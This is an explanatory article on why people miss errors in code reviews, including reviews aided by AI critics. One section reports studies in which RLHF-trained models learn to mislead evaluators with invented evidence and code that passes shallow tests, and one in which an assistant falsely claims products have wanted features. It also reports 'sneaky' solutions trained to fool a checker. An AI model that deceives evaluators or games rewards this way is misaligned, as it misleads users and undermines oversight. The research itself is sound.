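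A comment about one bug can help a reviewer find another bug that the comment doesn't mention. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers each review one of two Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half of the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment on one of the two similar bugs, and the researchers recorded whether the developers found the other two bugs.

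In the first change, the comment pointed out that the code would fail if a function received `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. In the second, it pointed out a corner case, an unusual input for which the code gave the wrong result.

| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for `null` | Another missing check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
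| Missing check for `null` | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Missing check for `null` | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The comment about `null` didn't say where the second missing check was or how it would fail, so it must have helped by suggesting a kind of problem to look for. Participants who missed the bug without the comment said they had concentrated on the logic, hadn't considered that the value could be `null`, or normally assume the calling code has checked. Most of these sound like inspection misses. But a developer who thinks the check is the caller's job may see the gap and not count it as a bug. The comment also showed that developer that another reviewer would count it, so it may have repaired a reporting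 miss.

The corner-case comment probably helped less because developers already look for corner cases. Knowing about one also does little to help a reviewer find the next.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that comments don't distract is weak. Across both changes, participants with a comment found the bug of the other kind in 27 of 43 reviews (63%), and those without one found it in 30 of 42 (71%). With samples this small, the true effect could plausibly range from a gain of about 11 percentage points to a loss of nearly 30.

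### A whole review as a starting point

Reviewers seem to have searched less on their own when they started from a complete draft review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small Java or Python programs with inserted issues, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. The researchers asked each developer to review one program with no draft, one with a draft review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) whose comments the developer could keep, edit or delete, and one with a draft review that covered every inserted issue. The researchers had written this last draft themselves but presented it as automated. Eighteen developers completed all three reviews, and the analysis covered 72 reviews, 24 for each starting point.

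| Starting point | Inserted issues in the final review | All issues reported (mean) | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already covered 42% of the inserted issues on average. If developers had kept those comments and found half of the remaining 58%, matching their rate when working alone, they would have reached 71%. Their final reviews covered only 50%, so they added about 8 of the 58 points, or one in seven of the issues ChatGPT missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. One of them was a serious error in a program that converts numbers, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal and so would turn 255 into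 377 instead of FF.

The researchers' explanation is that developers focused on the places ChatGPT had already flagged. Reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for reviews that started from ChatGPT's, although a typical review covered about as much code either way. Some of this narrowing is automatic, since developers who keep the same ChatGPT comments will comment on the same lines. Together with the one-in-seven estimate, the narrowing makes it likely that developers searched less, though it doesn't prove that they read the other lines less carefully.

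The extra issues in the ChatGPT-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the inserted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues an average of 1.6.

A single comment did little detectable harm in Spadini and colleagues' 2020 experiment. ChatGPT's reviews raised almost nine issues on average, and a list that long may give the impression that most of the work is done. The tasks also differed, since the 2020 participants were asked to continue a review rather than edit one. No experiment has compared the two formats directly.

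The 2024 study recommends that people finish their own review before they see the automated one. That order should keep their search for errors independent, but the researchers didn't test it, and they acknowledge that it saves no time.

### Checking the critique

A reviewer with a critique still has to decide whether it is right, which takes time even when the critique is correct. Developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments with the complete review, compared with 12 minutes working alone. The complete review didn't make them significantly more confident (3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.5). The researchers suggest that the comments pointed to problems without helping developers understand the program.

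On average, developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. A reviewer can keep a comment because they have checked it or because it sounds plausible, so a kept comment doesn't prove that the reviewer now understands the error they missed.

Critiques are hardest to check for knowledge misses, because a reviewer who lacks a fact can't easily tell whether a critique has it right. For example, a critique might include the false claim that the path check is safe because `startswith` compares whole directory names. A reviewer with the same mistaken belief would agree, and an unsure one might stop worrying. Either would need to open the manual or try an example to find the error. A critique of the discount code is easier to check, because the reviewer can compare it with the two functions on the page.

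A critique can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 228 pieces of code, half with a real vulnerability and half with the fix applied. Across two prompts, the models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, and 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. Another model checked most of the reasoning, and some of the ten were small or old, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

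In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported that a C function was vulnerable but gave a call to `sprintf` as the cause. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as "good practice". A developer who followed this advice would change the harmless line, leave the faulty one and think the problem was solved.

Other critiques report problems that don't exist, as CriticGPT's sometimes did. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge, without running tests, whether code meets its requirements, and that this bias arises when prompts ask for explanations and fixes. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold found something similar in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), when they asked six model configurations whether 4,618 correct definitions from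 an international standard were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 25% of them, and the others between 62% and 84%. In a sample of these rejections, most of the models had usually misread the definition or invented a fault.

A reproduction (an input and the result it produces) makes a critique much easier to check, because a person can run it without knowing the fact behind the bug. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction. But a reproduction only shows what the code does, and someone still has to decide whether the code should do it. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches in that study, 18 described a real flaw that the project's official fix also had.

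*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The agents' suggestions may have been worse or less relevant, or developers may have wrongly dismissed good ones, which would be reporting misses. Having to check AI suggestions may be one reason why, in the survey by Newman and colleagues, using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

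### What the models miss

Model reviewers are good at catching errors that textbooks describe but unreliable at catching violations of rules that the code doesn't state. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions and asked Claude to review each function five times. All five bugs were classic boundary errors, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point or a leap-year rule that ignores centuries. Claude caught the bug in all 25 reviews.

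In a second set of five functions, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude reviewed each function five times. It caught three of the bugs every time, a fourth bug four times, and the fifth bug never. The function with the missed bug estimated interest rates between known points along a straight line, although the convention in bond markets is to use a logarithmic scale. Halfway between 2 and 8, a straight line gives 5 and a logarithmic scale gives 4. In all five reviews of this function, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the calculation correct.

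The three bugs that Claude always caught left clues in the code, such as a fixed 365-day year. In an earlier version of the test, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions. Zietsman removed those conventions because a reviewer could just compare the code with the description, which is also a reason for a real team to write them down.

A third set went to four AI review tools from different companies. All four missed a hospital-coding rule in all 20 reviews. Another function swapped the reserve flying times that international aviation rules require, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude stated in all five of its reviews that the swapped figures were the official rule. A person who had doubted the figures might have accepted them after reading Claude's critique, which would have added a miss.

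These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test a hypothesis about what models would miss. Newer models have also come out since. The results show that such gaps exist, but they don't measure how common the gaps are in ordinary code.

#### Filling a gap from memory

A model's knowledge of a subject can also cause it to miss an error. Ejaz and colleagues altered the 4,618 definitions, often by deleting one phrase, and asked the models to judge the altered versions. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The altered version ended at "until a failure occurs". GPT-5.2 accepted it, and its explanation restored the missing reference to a primary element.

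The model's explanation contained the fact it needed, but the model failed to compare that fact with the text, so this was not a knowledge miss. People who know a subject may read an incomplete requirement the same way, although this study didn't test people.

Five of the six configurations rejected at least 89% of the altered definitions, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 accepted more of both kinds and rejected only 63% of the altered ones. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted an altered definition, it had detected the change but treated it as acceptable. Some of these acceptances are defensible, because a definition can lose a phrase and still be good enough for most readers.

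#### Describing a defect and passing the patch

The code-review experiment from November 2026 found the same pattern on a larger scale. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches to the web framework Django at three effort settings. The researchers classed 55 of the patches as wrong, which gave 495 reviews of wrong patches, and the models accepted the patch in 290 of these. In 111 of the acceptances, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it described part of the defect. Another 106 raised no concern.

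If a person had accepted those 111 patches, the acceptances would count as reporting misses, provided the defects really mattered. According to a model the researchers used as a check, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the 55 wrong patches got wrong. Some of the acceptances may therefore have been correct.

A person who uses such a reviewer should read its comments even when the verdict is to accept. Someone who read only the rejections would have found the defect described in 146 of the 495 reviews (29%). Reading the acceptances too would have raised that to 257 (52%).

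Memory may have made these reviews less accurate as well. When reviews by Opus, the largest model, relied on remembering Django's official fix, they accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for its other reviews. Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but those patches may also have been harder to judge.

### Where people and critics overlap

A critic helps most when it catches errors that people miss. If a person and a critic each miss 40% of errors, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) when their misses are unrelated, but 40% when they miss the same errors. The 16% figure also assumes that the person searches as hard with the critic as without it, which developers apparently did not do when they had ChatGPT's reviews.

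Current critics are likely to repair many inspection misses that involve familiar problems, such as the outdated MD5 algorithm in the experiment by Braz and colleagues and the missing `null` check in the 2020 experiment. Models have seen many cases of both. Critics should also repair many knowledge misses about widely used libraries, because their manuals are public.

Critiques are less likely to repair tracing misses across a large change. The AI reviewers described earlier did worse on larger changes and on bugs that required reasoning about several places in the code. When Lu and colleagues sorted their models' reasoning failures into twelve types, the most common were misreading how code behaves and drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence, which are errors of comprehension and logic much like a person's tracing misses. Invented details were less common. CriticGPT-era critiques also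 failed to help contractors judge hard programming problems, though today's models are far better at those problems.

People and critics are most likely to miss the same errors when finding them depends on an unwritten rule, such as how a particular company calculates its fees. A reviewer who was in the meeting where the team agreed on the rule can have an advantage that a better model would not remove. Newman and colleagues found that human reviewers are shifting towards questions of design and intent, where that advantage helps. A new employee, or a contractor who rates code for strangers, doesn't have it and will tend to miss the same errors as the critic.

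## Does training on human ratings change which errors get missed?

Training on human ratings discourages the errors that raters catch, but doesn't directly discourage the ones they miss. If some kinds of error are harder for raters to catch, those kinds should make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 errors that raters can find only if they have a particular fact, and 100 that they can find only by tracing through the answer. Suppose also that raters catch 40% of the errors that need a fact and 70% of those that need tracing. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 60 that need a fact and 30 that need tracing remain. The share that needs a fact rises from 50% to 67% (60 ÷ 90).

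An evaluator who reviews the trained model's answers starts from those 90 errors. With the same catch rates, they miss 36 that need a fact and 9 that need tracing:

| | Need a fact | Need tracing | Share that needs a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before training | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Missed before training | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Errors after training | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Missed after training | 36 | 9 | 80% |

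The number of missed errors halves, from 90 to 45, but a larger share of them now depends on facts.

### When training would have this effect

In practice, training changes how often a model produces certain kinds of output rather than removing errors one by one, so the arithmetic holds only under several conditions.

Training on human ratings discourages an error that raters notice only if they also rate the answer lower for it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark errors in chatbot answers and another group rate the same answers for overall quality. Refusals were associated with the largest drop in rating, and factual errors with a much smaller one. If raters barely penalise factual errors, training will do little to remove even the ones they notice.

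The model also has to be able to avoid the errors that raters penalise. If it can't follow a long chain of logic, it will keep making tracing errors however often raters mark it down for them.

What the model learns must not spread too far beyond the caught errors. A model that loses reward for 40 mistakes about library functions might become more careful about library functions in general, and mistakes like the 60 that raters missed would become rarer too.

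Finally, the errors that remain after training must not become harder to find. If training also made the model's code less readable, so that evaluators caught only 40% of the tracing errors, they would miss 36 errors that need a fact and 18 that need tracing. Of the missed errors, 67% would need a fact, the same share as before training.

How training on human ratings changes the mix of remaining errors depends on how often raters catch each kind. Raters who know a library well but have to review ten files at once may catch more of the errors that require knowing a fact, and training on their ratings would then leave a smaller share of those errors and a larger share of the others.

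### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people catch. They told models to answer cautiously or assertively, without showing the crowd workers this instruction. They then checked a sample of the answers on their own. The results below exclude refusals.

| Instruction | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
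|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

For every 100 answers in which the researchers would have found a factual error, the crowd workers would have found one in about 57 if the answers were worded cautiously and about 9 if they were worded assertively. These ratios are rough because the researchers checked only a sample and describe their own annotations as not strictly unbiased.

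Missing knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a confident tone doesn't change what a rater knows. Crowd workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they may have checked less when an answer sounded confident. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer facts, which may have made their errors easier to find.

Raters gave assertive answers higher scores for quality (a correlation of 0.68), so a model trained on such scores could learn to sound more confident. The study offers only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same rated quality. But the two models differed in other ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores in training.

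### Before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared what people approved before and after training. The study used two small models, both now long outdated.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved an algorithmic problem, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

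The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated a rater by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They based this on a pilot in which evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

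| Training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. A drop in effort can't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for question answering in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Training barely improved the models' accuracy.

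Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Evaluators' approval of wrong outputs then rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the increase.

#### How the wrong outputs changed

From evaluators' explanations, Wen and colleagues identified several ways in which the wrong outputs had changed. Sorted by the miss that each one invites, they are:

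| Change after training | Most likely miss |
|---|---|
| More convincing invented evidence | Inspection, because the evaluator could check it against the passage |
| Better-chosen quotations that seem to support the wrong answer | Inspection if the evaluator doesn't read the surrounding text, tracing if they read it but don't see the conflict |
| Arguments that no longer contradict themselves | Inspection, because the evaluator now has to go to the passage to find the error |
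| Subtler mistakes about cause and effect | Tracing |
| Programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow | Tracing |
| Programs that pass the evaluator's own simple tests | Inspection, because the evaluator didn't try the kind of input that fails |
| Fewer mistakes at the edges of a list | Inspection, if the evaluator looks for this familiar problem and stops there |

In one example, both versions of the model wrote a wrong program for the same problem. The original model's program had the error in a clearly separated function and failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program used nested loops and passed every test the evaluator wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original. The evaluator couldn't easily follow the trained model's code and so relied on tests that were too simple to expose the error.

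None of these changes clearly makes a knowledge miss more likely. The passage supplied the facts for question answering, and the programming problems needed little beyond basic Python, so the experiment can't show whether training shifts errors towards those that evaluators miss because they lack facts. It is better evidence for the general idea that training favours whatever the reward doesn't check. Wen and colleagues didn't count how often each change misled someone, so we can't tell whether inspection or tracing misses increased more.

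### A disputed experiment

The question-answering results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that during training the model was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage, when the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could judge little except whether the argument sounded convincing.

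Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

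The original researchers defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that human raters with little time can't check long sources either.

The experiment can reasonably be defended as a model of inspection misses. A reward model without the passage resembles a rater who never opens the source, and training on such a rater's scores should produce arguments that are convincing whether or not they are true. But the 2024 paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention that the reward models lacked the passage. The effect should be weaker for developers whose raters check sources.

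The critique doesn't fully settle the human results, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. Nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong would have been easier or harder for people to catch. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

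### When the user can't see the fact

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the person judging the answer lacks the relevant fact by design. In their simulated shop, an AI assistant has information about each product's features, but the customer can see only the price. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

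After training on human ratings, the assistant was far more likely to claim that a product had the feature the customer wanted. When its information didn't say whether the feature was present, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Training had a much smaller effect on the assistant's estimates of what was true, so it hadn't simply become confused about the products.

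Training created new errors here, whereas in the arithmetic at the start of this section it could only reduce them. For every 100 products without the feature, false claims rose from about 12 to 68. A customer who can't check a claim may reward a pleasing falsehood over a disappointing truth, and training on that reward can make knowledge misses more numerous as well as a larger share of the total.

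### Training for answers that people can check

Training without human ratings can also make answers harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately as training went on. The problems still needed only school maths, so the extra mistakes were probably tracing misses, or inspection misses by contractors who ran out of time.

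The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. Each round had two stages:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

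Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct more often. The evaluation used about 16,000 judgements. Contractors saw the solutions in random order, so practice is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The errors in the sneaky solutions became harder to catch. An early solution contained several obvious mistakes, such as 45 + 90 = 110. In a later one, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. Everything after that follows correctly, so a reader needs no special knowledge to find the error but does have to redo the division. Contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. However, this result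 comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected it.

The helpful model, which was trained for checkability, solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss in accuracy by using a second model to rewrite the first model's solutions to be easier to check. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

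### Does the effect persist in current models?

No experiment described here measured whether training on human ratings makes a current frontier model's errors harder to catch. Researchers would need to show people wrong outputs from the same model before and after that training, and outsiders rarely have access to both versions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

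Participants in the 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues often left hidden defects in a coding agent's work unfixed. The study didn't compare versions of a model, so it can't show whether training on human ratings made the defects harder to find.

Automatic tests now provide part of the reward in training, and this also affects which errors remain. A model trained to pass tests should make fewer of the errors that tests catch, including many that a person would have to trace through the code to find. Errors that no test covers, such as a missing security check or a broken unwritten rule, would then make up a larger share of those that reach a human reviewer, even if no rater had ever scored the model's code.

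## How can an experiment identify the cause of a miss?

When a reviewer approves code that contains the faulty path check, an experimenter can see the miss but not its cause. It is a knowledge miss if the reviewer would have found the flaw had they known how `startswith` works, an inspection miss if they would have found it by looking at the line, and a tracing miss if they would have found it by following the logic. Nobody can check directly what the reviewer would have done, because a reviewer can see the code for the first time only once. Researchers have to help the same reviewer afterwards, or give different help to different groups, and infer the cause from which help led reviewers to find the flaw.

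### Asking reviewers and testing what they know

The easiest method is to ask reviewers why they missed the error. People can often say that they had never heard of a kind of attack, but they are poor at remembering where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and sometimes had to click on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked. A reviewer who says "I did read that line" may therefore be honestly reporting what a reviewer would normally read.

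Self-reports are more useful when researchers compare answers from the same person. Dissanayake and colleagues asked people supervising a coding agent to rate how thoroughly they had checked each task. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the defect they caught. Some of that gap may arise because finding a bug makes a check feel thorough.

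Researchers can also test whether a reviewer knows the relevant fact, for example by asking whether "/safedir_other/notes.txt" would pass the path check. They have to ask after the review, because asking beforehand would hint at the flaw. A reviewer who gives the wrong answer probably could not have found the flaw by reading the line more carefully.

A right answer is harder to interpret, because the question may have reminded the reviewer of something they didn't think of during the review, or they may have guessed. Suppose 40 people miss the flaw and 28 of them then answer a yes-or-no question correctly. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, and half of them guessed right, then only 16 people knew it and 12 guessed correctly. But if all 12 wrong answers came from people who firmly held a mistaken belief and so didn't guess, all 28 may have known. Researchers should give the same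 test to reviewers who found the flaw. If both groups do equally well, knowing the tested fact probably doesn't explain why one group found the flaw and the other missed it.

### Warnings and graded hints

Researchers can warn reviewers that there is an error and have them look again, as Braz and colleagues did. This identifies reviewers who can find the error once they know there is one, provided that a comparison group also looks again without a warning.

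The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants then fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Even so, a single warning given before six files may not still work on the last one.

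A researcher can learn more by giving a reviewer who has missed an error a series of increasingly helpful hints and recording which one leads them to find it. For the path check, the hints could resemble the three critiques compared earlier: the line's location, then the manual's entry for `startswith`, then a worked trace of one bad path. Finding the flaw after the first hint suggests an inspection miss, after the second a knowledge miss, and after the third a tracing miss.

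However, the hints accumulate, so a reviewer who succeeds after reading the manual has also had the location and more time, and might have succeeded with the trace alone. Because the trace comes last, its measured effect includes only errors that reviewers still missed after the other hints. Giving half of the reviewers the hints in a different order would show how much the order matters.

Researchers can avoid this build-up by giving each group only one form of help. Jain and colleagues, for example, showed separate groups of crowd workers different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's search results made no significant difference, but seeing the results together with quotations the AI had selected raised accuracy to 73.3%. The quotations also showed workers where to look,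 so even this design doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

Comparing different tasks is even riskier. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a model split each question into parts, proposed answers, and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual questions. The larger gain doesn't establish that long passages cause more tracing misses or that smaller steps repair those misses, because the two sets of questions differed in many ways, participants could see the model's proposed answers, and the model put together the final answer.

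### Eye tracking

Eye tracking records where a reviewer looked without relying on their memory. The 1978 scheme by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, introduced in the first section, depends on two cut-offs, which *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives as 2.8 degrees of visual angle and 600 milliseconds.

| Reader's gaze | Name in radiology | Share of misses | Likely cause, in terms of the four steps |
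|---|---|---|---|
| Never came within 2.8 degrees | Search error | 30% | Inspection |
| Came within 2.8 degrees for less than 600 ms | Recognition error | 25% | Usually inspection, sometimes knowledge |
| Stayed within 2.8 degrees for longer | Decision error | 45% | Knowledge, tracing or reporting |

The scheme is best at identifying readers who never looked. But Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists look at less of an image as they gain expertise, so not looking can be a sign of skill.

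The shares also depend on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but made up a fairly small share in a study of chest CT scans. When radiologists viewed a virtual fly-through of the colon, search errors almost disappeared. We therefore have no reason to expect the same 30%, 25% and 45% split in code review.

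The cut-offs don't suit code either. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 2.8 degrees is about 3 centimetres, enough to cover several lines above and below the one that matters. 600 milliseconds is also very little time to understand a line. Khojah and colleagues count a pause of the eyes as a fixation only if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds, so three short fixations would be enough for a miss to be classified as a "decision error".

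Matching a person's gaze to lines of code is difficult. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), a study of brain activity in people reading code, discarded 294 of its 1,727 trials (17%). In 192 of those 294, the researchers couldn't confidently tell which lines the person had been looking at.

#### Twelve security professionals

In *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training* (2024), Riegel Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 security professionals as they searched five short C++ programs for vulnerabilities. All 12 found an SQL injection flaw, after looking at the vulnerable lines for an average of 23 seconds. Only two found a flaw that let the program write outside its allotted memory, although participants looked at those lines for an average of 51 seconds.

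Most of the ten people who missed the memory flaw had probably looked at it. If the average covers all 12 participants, they spent a total of 612 seconds on the flawed lines. Even if the two who found the flaw had each spent four minutes there, the other ten would have averaged about 13 seconds. Under the radiology scheme, most of their misses would count as decision errors. Riegel Correia and colleagues suggest that memory flaws are less widely recognised or understood than SQL injection, which points to knowledge misses, but they didn't test what participants knew. Some may have understood such flaws in general but failed to follow this program.

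The researchers did not sort misses by the radiology scheme, and their comparison of people who found a flaw with people who didn't is hard to rely on. They write that people who missed a flaw looked at the vulnerable lines for longer on average, but also that people who found it spent considerably more time there in most of the programs. They also show a map of where people who missed the SQL injection had looked, although they report that nobody missed it. A better study could find either pattern, because a confused reviewer may stare at a line and a reviewer who suspects a problem may stay to confirm it.

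Measures of gaze over a whole task have a related problem. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people moved their eyes between fewer points per minute when they fixed the hidden defect than when they didn't (147 compared with 167). Among the 16 people who fixed the defect on some tasks but not on others, the difference was reversed, so the overall comparison partly reflected differences between people.

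Eye tracking is more informative when researchers combine it with a hint. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which researchers showed radiologists the places where they had looked for a long time but reported nothing, which improved their performance. A radiologist who reports a nodule after such a hint probably already had the knowledge needed to recognize it. Researchers could do the same with lines of code.

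### Records of what reviewers checked

Programmers leave a record that radiologists don't, because they run code. Dissanayake and colleagues used logs of participants' tests, edits and questions to the agent to work out how far each person's checking had gone. Participants left 43 hidden defects unfixed:

| How far the checking went | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the check that the task required | 6 |
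| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tests of a different risk | 5 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. For a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, it gave a balance of 50 instead of 0. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this.

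Participants failed to recognise 39 of the defects, and in 34 of these cases they had never produced evidence that would have exposed the problem. These 34 may be inspection misses, but only if the participants could have found the errors, and we can't tell that from a log. Someone may run only general checks because they don't understand the code well enough to think of a better one. One participant explained that they had understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, so they had accepted the code and run the tests.

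Logs also don't record silent reading. On tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't fix it, so some of the most useful checking may be absent from the logs.

### Matched errors

Researchers can vary the error instead of giving hints. They write two versions of a program that differ in one respect, give each version to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many in each half find the flaw.

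To isolate a missing fact, they could replace `startswith` in the path check with a function whose contents are on the page:

```
def begins_with(path, folder):
    return path[:len(folder)] == folder
```

This function gives the same result as `startswith` for every path, so both programs have the same flaw. But a reviewer can now see that the code compares only the first few characters. If 50% of reviewers find the flaw in this version and 30% find it in the original, then showing the function's behaviour raises detection by 20 percentage points. Some of that increase may not come from supplying missing knowledge. An unfamiliar function may attract attention that `startswith` does not, so the new version could also prevent some inspection misses.

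Researchers could isolate the effect of the length of the logic with two versions of the discount bug, in which one function returns 15 and another expects 0.15. The 15 would go straight to the second function in one version and pass through four other functions first in the other. Both versions should contain all of these functions, so that reviewers have the same amount to read. If fewer people find the bug in the longer chain, difficulty tracing the value is the most likely explanation. Baum and colleagues used a similar design when they compared reversed function calls in small and large changes, but their large changes also gave reviewers more to skim.

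Comparing matched errors measures an average effect, so it can't show why a particular reviewer missed a particular bug. Researchers also need many pairs, because with only one, an accidental difference in difficulty could easily look like the effect of a missing fact. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of participants who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

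### Two kinds of help at once

When an error requires both a fact and several steps of logic, researchers need to vary both kinds of help. Suppose they randomly divide reviewers into four groups. One group gets no help, one gets the documentation for an unfamiliar function, one gets a trace that sets out the program's steps, and one gets both. These invented results show the share of reviewers in each group who find the error:

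| | No trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 30% | 40% |
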